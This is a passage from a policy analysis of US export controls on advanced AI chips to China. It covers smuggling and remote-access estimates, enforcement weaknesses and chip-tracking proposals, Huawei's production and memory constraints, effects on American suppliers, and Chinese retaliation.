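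Huang gave no number. He said that Nvidia had not knowingly diverted anything and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, though it was still investigating. His testimony settles whether smuggling happens, but it doesn't help in choosing between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

### Chips that stay abroad

The evidence on chips bought through overseas subsidiaries is the weakest. One source told the South China Morning Post that Chinese companies had probably bought hundreds of thousands of advanced chips this way, according to Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026). Many of these chips would be in data centres outside China. ChinaTalk's estimate of remote access includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad, so adding the two figures would count some chips twice.

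ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies used about 1.03 million H100-equivalents remotely, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria collected reports of known projects, gave each a range of possible sizes, and added an allowance for unreported projects. The largest uncertainty was a cluster in Johor that Oracle operates and ByteDance uses. Zakaria asked the four main American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, but none would say.

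King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, gives a wider range, from 670,000 to about 9 million H100-equivalents. The lower figure comes from reported deals. For the upper figure, King started with the 20 million sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025 and subtracted chips sold to China, chips owned by companies that don't rent them out, and chips set aside for American AI developers. The remaining 9 million is what Chinese companies could have rented if nobody else had rented any. King thinks the true number is probably near the lower figure.

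In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100-equivalents, roughly 50 times the November 2026 limit for a foreign data centre. Carnegie adds that Chinese customers had reserved much of South-East Asia's computing power under five-to-seven-year contracts, so the November 2026 rule affects commitments that were lawful when made.

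The Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have used chips in South-East Asia to train their latest language models. Zakaria doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in sending data to and from China, but chips in a training run exchange data mostly with each other, inside the data centre. Chinese limits on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle than the delay.

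### Licensed sales

The House Foreign Affairs Committee disclosed in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had approved 879,000 H200s and MI325Xs for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Companies had asked for 3.4 million, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies.

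Jeffrey Kessler of BIS told the committee in July that shipments of approved chips had begun but were very few. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the following quarter would come to about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each, roughly the average price implied by The Information's figures. That is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 H200s reported to be waiting in Hong Kong in November. One of the numbers may be wrong, or Nvidia may not have counted most of those chips as sold.

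### China's total, and what it might have been

ChinaTalk's April 2026 count puts the routes together with legal purchases and Chinese production:

| Source | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Chips used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
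| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The first figure is the most reliable because it comes mostly from the sellers' public accounts. It doesn't include the H200 licences. Remote access makes up 36 per cent of the total, close to the two-fifths ChinaTalk gave in November without explaining its method. Replacing ChinaTalk's smuggling figure with Epoch AI's would raise the total to about 3 million.

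A second ChinaTalk article also reached about 2.8 million, by estimating how much computing power Chinese companies need to train and run their models. The analysts compared their work only after finishing, but the second calculation involved more guesswork, so part of the agreement may be luck.

The leading chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide, and Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 14 per cent of that. Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips have ended up since 2022, and found 72 per cent of the computing power in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* reports an estimate that OpenAI alone has about as much computing power as the whole Chinese AI industry. Smuggled chips are about 3 per cent of the world total but, on Epoch AI's figures,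 about a third of China's, so they matter much more to Chinese companies than to the overall American lead.

To judge the controls, one has to compare these numbers with what China would have bought without them. Nvidia said in late 2023 that China and a few other affected destinations had been providing 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI estimates that almost 4 million of the world's H100-equivalents are Google's own chips, which Google does not sell in China. If Chinese companies had bought a similar share of the remaining 16 million:

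20 per cent: 0.20 × 16 million = 3.2 million

25 per cent: 0.25 × 16 million = 4 million

Chinese firms obtained about 1.1 million foreign chips, counting legal purchases and Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling. This suggests that the controls kept out roughly two-thirds or more of the chips China would otherwise have imported. Remote access then offset between a third and a half of the shortfall. The calculation is crude because it treats a share of revenue as a share of computing power and assumes that Chinese demand would have kept pace with American demand, which it might not have.

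Companies applied for licences to send China 3.4 million chips in six months, about five times Epoch AI's estimate of the total number smuggled there through 2025. Some probably asked for more than they needed, expecting BIS to approve only part of each request.

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much new computing power as China from chips produced in 2026. The multiple depends on how one measures the speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

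Smuggled chips cost more than chips bought legally. Epoch AI lists one broker's deal in which servers with a manufacturer's price of $50 million sold for $103 million, and another in which the price rose from $180 million to $230 million. Buyers also can't expect Nvidia to repair the servers.

Smuggling cases are a poor reason to abandon the present controls. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, smugglers delivered less than half of the chips China would probably have bought on an open market. People who favour selling to China fairly argue that these cases prove the controls leak but do not prove that tighter ones would work.

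### Why enforcement is weak

BIS has lost 101 employees, 19 per cent of its staff, according to a Bloomberg analysis reported by Tom's Hardware. The agency also has to work on tariff investigations, and Kessler insists on examining nearly every licence application himself. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, think that even this funding would not fully close its resource gap.

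Nvidia's supply chain makes chips harder to trace. The company sells some chips directly and others through server builders and distributors, and the distributors usually sell to smaller resellers around the world. Huang told the Senate that smuggling happened "somewhere down the road, from our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The first seller is liable for a later diversion only if it had knowledge of it, which includes deliberately avoiding the facts.

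The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) describes how little the first seller may know about where its chips end up. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips was found in a Shanghai data centre, and the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte traced its serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte said it had all the necessary permits and a signed promise not to resell the rack to restricted destinations.

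Foreign governments differ in how much they help the US enforce its chip controls. Singapore does not enforce unilateral US controls, though its police have charged four people and four companies with lying to server suppliers about who would use the equipment. Malaysia requires a permit for onward shipments of American AI chips, but its government admits that it lacks specific laws to stop physical re-exports.

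The main recent cases are:

| Case | Sum or quantity | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers | Liaw has pleaded not guilty |
| "GPU partnership" case, March 2026 | $170 million | Federal case |
| Greg Lui, owner of Earthmade Computer, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Charged |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
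| Seizures by Malaysian customs, 2026 | More than $25 million across at least five cases | Investigation continues |

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say the defendants steered $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company in South-East Asia. Epoch AI notes that the indictment explicitly describes only $510 million worth as reaching China, though other passages suggest that most did. Prosecutors did not charge Super Micro itself (Fortune, 2026). BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* gives the sum for the second March case. The Malaysian total, from Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, is less than 1 per cent of the gap Epoch AI found in the earlier trade records.

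A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison, and BIS can fine a company up to twice the value of the sale. But few suppliers have paid fines close to that limit. Seagate's $300 million settlement was just over a quarter of the value of the disk drives it had sold to Huawei. ChinaTalk argued in November that export controls need their "BNP Paribas moment", meaning a fine like the nearly $9 billion that the French bank paid in 2014 for breaking American sanctions.

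### Tracking and inspecting chips

The Chip Security Act would require tracking of advanced AI chips sent abroad. Nvidia's tracking software, Fleet Intelligence, can report processors' locations for government audits.

Timing a chip's answers to a trusted server, the method proposed for treaty inspections, works because signals in optical fibre travel at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shanghai is about 3,800 km from Singapore, so a chip there cannot answer a server in Singapore faster than:

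2 × 3,800 ÷ 200 = 38 milliseconds

A chip in Johor, next to Singapore, can respond in a few milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the response but can't speed it up, so a fast response is good evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has extracted its key.

The location check doesn't work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they are switched off. It also can't locate a disconnected chip, and smugglers have good reason to keep chips disconnected. BIS would therefore mostly learn that a chip had stopped responding, and somebody would then have to find out why.

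Avellar and Grunewald assess ten methods that they think governments and companies could introduce within about a year. Their ratings for six of them are:

| Method | Rated effectiveness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Checking export documents | Low | People can forge them |
| Visiting the data centre | High | Needs many inspectors |
| Video inspection | Medium | Operators can stage it or use AI-generated images |
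| Timing a chip's answers | High | Cannot track chips before installation |
| Asking customers to return random chips at short notice | High | Disrupts honest customers |
| Checking buyers' ownership and background | Medium | Does not monitor buyers after the sale |

Inspectors also need to know how many chips should be in the building. BIS has records of what exporters have shipped, but its general record-keeping rules don't require data centres to keep an inventory. Inspectors can also be misled. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers in place of equipment that had already gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the machines work and check the credentials of the people showing them around.

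One proposal is to use private auditors to make up for the shortage of BIS staff, much as companies already pay accountants to check their books. BIS would first have to set up a system for accrediting them. Auditors paid by the companies they inspect would also have a reason to be lenient, so BIS would still need to check some of their work.

The location checks would not help with rented chips, because those chips are where the seller said they would be. Auditors would instead have to examine how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as moderately effective, but it is not yet used to enforce export controls.

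## Chinese substitutes, costs to suppliers and retaliation

Better tracking and inspection would affect only foreign chips, and Chinese companies can also buy processors that Huawei and its domestic rivals design and make in China. Critics of export controls argue that they speed up the Chinese industry's development by sending it customers who would otherwise buy from Nvidia. Supporters reply that the controls slow its development by denying it memory and chipmaking machines. The controls cost American suppliers sales, and China has answered with controls of its own.

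### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will sell about 5.9 million processors. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, roughly half as many as Nvidia's H100 of 2022. In H100-equivalents, Huawei's output comes to 880,000 and Nvidia's to 23 million:

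880,000 ÷ 23 million ≈ 3.8 per cent

Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges, the share is only 6 per cent. But 880,000 is close to China's total stock of domestic chips, which ChinaTalk put at 904,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026.

The Ascend 950 has a total processing performance (TPP), a measure used in the US export thresholds, of about 8,000. That is more than three times the TPP of the H20, which Washington once blocked, and about half that of the H200, which BIS is now willing to license.

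IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* gives a lower estimate of Huawei's output. It summarises a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. The 910C and the 950 each contain two processor dies, so 1.6 million dies would be enough for about 800,000 chips, just over half of Epoch AI's figure. Epoch AI's figure is still a modelled estimate, but it is probably closer. Bloomberg was reporting a plan from 2025, while Epoch AI worked from Huawei's memory supplies and reached a total that matches a later Wall Street Journal report.

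Cambricon, another Chinese supplier, is aiming for 500,000 AI chips in 2026, though Tom's Hardware notes that it has to compete with Huawei for SMIC's production lines.

Forecasts of Chinese chipmakers' share of China's AI chip market range from 50 per cent, by the research firm TrendForce, to 90 per cent, in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expects Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of AI servers. These shares can rise simply because Nvidia sells less, so they are a poor measure of how much computing power Chinese companies have.

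### Yields and memory

SMIC makes Huawei's processors without extreme ultraviolet lithography. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is moving to. In an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, David Dai of the broker Bernstein said China's chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

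Low yields make the problem worse, especially for large chips, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this by assuming that 70 per cent of the dies for a Huawei phone processor, which measure 137 mm², come out usable. At the same defect rate, the yields for the two Ascend dies would be:

Ascend 950, about 400 mm²: 0.7^(400 ÷ 137) ≈ 35 per cent

Ascend 910C, about 665 mm²: 0.7^(665 ÷ 137) ≈ 18 per cent

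The first result is close to the 40 per cent that industry insiders gave The Economist for advanced Chinese chips. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950. Huawei could use larger dies in the 910C because many of them came from TSMC. The research firm SemiAnalysis, cited by The Decoder, estimated that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC dies.

Production at SMIC is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to finished chip, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. But SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would soon have enough capacity for Ascend production. It expected SMIC to process about 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and Ascend production to need at most 20,000.

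SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI agree that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tighter limit. Chinese companies built up about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before the American control of December 2024 took effect, and Epoch AI expects the last of them to run out in 2026. Its estimate of Huawei's output depends on where the memory comes from:

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
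| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips use no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR mainly for reading users' prompts, which depends less on fast memory than writing answers does. This is a clever way to use a poor component, but it is also good evidence that the memory control has worked, because Huawei probably would not have chosen to give its main chip of 2026 half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor.

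The figures for the 950DT are the least well supported. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei had not named the source of the HBM it was shipping. TrendForce summarises reports that CXMT, the leading Chinese candidate, has begun small-scale production of HBM3E, a recent generation, and plans a large expansion in 2027. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative because it relies on unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. Without any 950DTs, Huawei's total for the year would fall to about 1.2 million chips.

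Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output, if it had to rely on Chinese HBM alone. Smuggling ten times that much HBM would raise the share only to about 11 per cent. By then the gap in memory supply should be much narrower, and the weakness of each Huawei chip would matter more. The forecast assumes that SMIC gets no extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. Scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built a prototype, but it is far from ready for continuous use in a factory.

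### Who caused the rise of Chinese toolmakers

Bernstein estimates that Chinese companies' share of the chipmaking tools sold in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives a steeper rise, from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025. The two sets of figures probably measure different things, but both show Chinese toolmakers gaining market share quickly.

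In the CSIS article, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell credit the controls with much of the shift to Chinese chips and tools. The Chinese government had pressed companies to buy them for decades, but many resisted because foreign ones were better. Once the United States had shown that it could cut off supplies, companies had a reason to buy Chinese equipment even if it was worse. By 2025, Chinese companies supplied about 40 per cent of the country's etching and deposition equipment.

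Another CSIS analysis, *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, argues that China's drive for self-reliance began before the controls. A Chinese government plan of 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. In 2015 a technical roadmap for the Made in China 2025 programme set targets for toolmakers to reach by 2025, including a 30 per cent share of equipment for 20–14 nm chips and a Chinese immersion lithography machine. Research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though a little more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate solar cells and the equipment for making them, although the United States never put export controls on either.

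These documents show what Beijing wanted, but not why Chinese toolmakers' customers changed their minds. Fifteen years after the 2006 plan, Chinese toolmakers still had less than a tenth of their home market. The same CSIS study gives an example of a company acting out of fear of controls. In 2019 the memory maker YMTC started replacing its American suppliers, although no significant American control applied to it at the time. More than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full time.

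Until October 2022, Chinese toolmakers could generally buy American components and hire American experts. The controls therefore probably made their tools harder to improve, but also brought them more customers. So far, for older chips, which nearly all Chinese tools are used to make, the extra customers seem to have helped more than the lost access has hurt. The big gains in etching and deposition, where American companies are strong, fit this explanation. So does China's very small output of immersion lithography machines, which ASML has gone on selling there, though those machines are also much harder to copy.

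### What American suppliers lost

The most careful study of the cost to American companies is by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They matched the Chinese organisations on three BIS lists, including the Entity List, with records of who supplied whom. They then followed the share prices of 156 American suppliers around 250 announcements between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 trading days or so after a customer's listing, a supplier's shares fell about 2.5 per cent more than movements in the wider market could explain. The average loss was $857 million:

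156 × $857 million ≈ $134 billion

The study's rounded total of $130 billion is the fall in the companies' market value, not their lost sales. A few very large companies probably account for much of it.

Company accounts show the lasting damage better. The affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent compared with American exporters of similar size in the same industry. They also cut ties with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, perhaps fearing that those customers would pass goods on to listed companies or be listed next. In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not find enough new customers in the United States or allied countries to make up for the loss.

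Chinese companies adapted faster. Those on the Entity List found new Chinese suppliers, and their existing foreign suppliers earned more. Another study, *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*, found a similar pattern in share prices. After a listing, American suppliers had abnormal returns of −2.93 per cent and Chinese suppliers +3.48 per cent.

The controls hurt American toolmakers less than might be expected at first. CSIS found that Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. Chinese factories were buying early in case the rules got tighter, so some of these sales replaced later ones. Nvidia had less time to adjust. When the government restricted the H20 in 2025, the company expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in one quarter, according to a report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). That article also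 cites a CSIS study of 30 companies by Andreas Schumacher, which found no harm to innovation. Shareholders and some workers have lost a good deal so far, but there is little evidence that these losses have weakened American research.

### Whether targeted companies innovate more

If export controls drive Chinese companies to invent their own technology, companies subject to the controls should do more research than similar companies that are not. Economists who have tested this disagree. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2007 American rule on goods that could help China's military. Four other studies examined Chinese companies on BIS's lists: *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*; *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025); *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and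 Sarzosa, 2026); and the World Bank paper by Cao and colleagues.

| Study | Comparison | Result for targeted companies |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Importers of 59 controlled products and of 18 that BIS dropped from the draft rule | Research spending up 49.1%, patent applications up 41.3% |
| *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* | Manufacturers on the stock market, on and off BIS's lists | Research intensity up 16.58% the next year |
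| Hayakawa and Yang | Listed companies and similar ones, 2015–2022 | No increase in research spending |
| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed companies and similar ones, 2006–2021 | Fewer patents, and less important ones |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed companies and similar ones, 2012–2024 | Revenue down 58%, jobs down 33%, assets down 36% |

Liu and colleagues make the cleanest comparison, between importers of the 59 products BIS controlled and importers of 18 it removed from the planned list after public comments. Because BIS had planned to control all 77, the two groups were much alike, though it did not choose the 18 at random. It considered each product's military usefulness and whether China could buy it elsewhere. Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods filed more than four times as many related patents as before. This is strong evidence that controls can stimulate innovation,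 but most of these goods were far simpler than an AI processor, and patenting improvements to them may not bring a company closer to making 3 nm chips.

The increase in research intensity may be partly an illusion. Economists usually measure it as research spending divided by revenue, and listed companies tend to lose revenue. If a company's research budget stayed the same, its intensity would rise by 16.58 per cent when its revenue fell by about 14 per cent:

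1 ÷ 1.1658 ≈ 0.86

Cao and colleagues found that the fall in patents came entirely from companies that had previously worked with American inventors. This may help to explain the split, because a company can try to design its own replacement for a foreign part but may have fewer resources for research after losing its foreign partners.

Albertson and colleagues conclude that listing shrinks companies but does not, on average, drive them out of business. The shrinkage is plausible, though a company that moves its business to an unlisted sister company would also seem to shrink, and they acknowledge that they cannot observe such moves. The conclusion about survival is much weaker, because they included only companies with at least three years of data after listing, which excludes any that closed within a year or two.

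### Why cause is hard to isolate

BIS tends to list large companies in fields that the Chinese government also favours, and Beijing often gives those companies extra money after a listing. Researchers therefore cannot easily tell whether the listing or the subsidy led a company to spend more on research, and the subsidy may itself be a response to the listing.

American suppliers dropped unlisted Chinese customers too, so a study that compares listed companies with unlisted ones will understate the harm. Tariffs, the pandemic and a Chinese property slump also hit many of the same companies in the same years.

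Patents are also an imperfect measure. Companies can file them to win subsidies and may keep their most sensitive work secret. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 per cent in restricted fields relative to other fields. This could mean that less technology reached China, or only that American companies saw less reason to protect it there.

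Sector-wide rules are harder to study than Entity List listings. The October 2022 rules applied to every company in China at once, so researchers have no unaffected group of Chinese chipmakers for comparison. Most of the econometric evidence therefore concerns listings, many from before 2022, and applying it to AI chip controls requires extrapolation.

### How China has retaliated

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control of raw materials. On 3 December 2024, a day after the United States issued its controls on HBM and chipmaking tools, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It suspended the ban in November 2025. In April 2025, after new American tariffs, China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets. In October 2025 it issued much broader rules, which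 also covered some goods made outside China.

China also has a version of the Entity List, called the "unreliable entity list". Its commerce ministry can ban foreign companies on the list from trading with China or investing there. In October 2025 the ministry added TechInsights, which had found the TSMC die in a Huawei processor, and barred Chinese organisations from giving it information.

Foreign companies can also get into legal trouble in China for obeying US rules. Under a 2021 law, a Chinese company can sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign measures against it, and in 2026 the government issued further decrees against obeying foreign sanctions. A German supplier that stops selling to Huawei to comply with US law could therefore be sued in China. US penalties are a greater threat to most such companies, but the Chinese law gives them a reason to avoid explaining their decisions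 in writing.

Beijing has also restricted purchases of American chips. CSIS reports that the government has encouraged companies to avoid them "unless absolutely necessary" and was planning to cap the number of advanced AI chips they could import. In May 2026 Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* attributed the blocked H200 deliveries to customs disputes and American demands to monitor how buyers used the chips. The monitoring demands may therefore have given Beijing another reason to refuse chips it already wanted companies to avoid.

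On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use it through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so the draft would not stop anyone from downloading existing Chinese open models.

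### The truce

China issued its rare-earth rules in October 2025, ten days after BIS announced the Affiliates Rule on companies half-owned by listed ones. On 30 October the two governments reached a truce at a summit in South Korea. According to Mondaq, the United States suspended the Affiliates Rule and China suspended its rare-earth restrictions. The April licensing requirement stayed in place. In September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the truce would continue until 10 January 2027.

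The deal was uneven. Both governments gave up rules that were only weeks old, but China kept a working licence system for rare earths, while BIS went back to naming subsidiaries one at a time. Beijing also saw that the threat of shortages could reverse an American export control, as it had in July, when BIS dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software.

The truce has not stopped every new control. BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips on 19 November 2026 and listed Megaspeed four days later. Both measures mainly targeted data centres and companies in South-East Asia, which may have made them easier for Beijing to tolerate. If the truce expires in January, exporters could face the Affiliates Rule and renewed rare-earth shortages at about the same time.

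### Does Huawei gain a protected market?

Nvidia argues that keeping it out of China gives Huawei a protected market, and that Huawei can use the profits and experience to improve its chips and eventually sell them elsewhere. Jensen Huang said in 2026 that Nvidia's position in China had "dropped to zero", though the company sold some licensed chips there that year. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to reach $12 billion in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025.

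Nvidia's strongest argument is about software. Most AI developers use Nvidia's CUDA software, and Huawei's alternative, CANN, is much less mature. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Developers who must use Ascend will find such faults and help Huawei fix them. Epoch AI accepts that this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but says that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia chips when they can get them.

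The reply is that Huawei can't make enough chips to fill the market it has gained. Rising prices support this. TrendForce reports that an Ascend 950PR card cost about 60,000 yuan at the start of 2026 and more than 80,000 by September, and that the price of the older 910C also rose by over a fifth. Sellers can rarely raise the price of an ageing product unless buyers lack alternatives. As long as Huawei sells everything it can make, letting Nvidia back in would add to China's computing power without taking many sales from Huawei, although it would probably lower Huawei's prices.

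For now the reply is stronger, and because Beijing also limits American chips, Washington could not open the market to Nvidia by itself. That may change if Chinese HBM production grows as fast as Epoch AI expects. Huawei would then have more chips to sell by 2028, and each Nvidia sale would be more likely to displace a Huawei sale.
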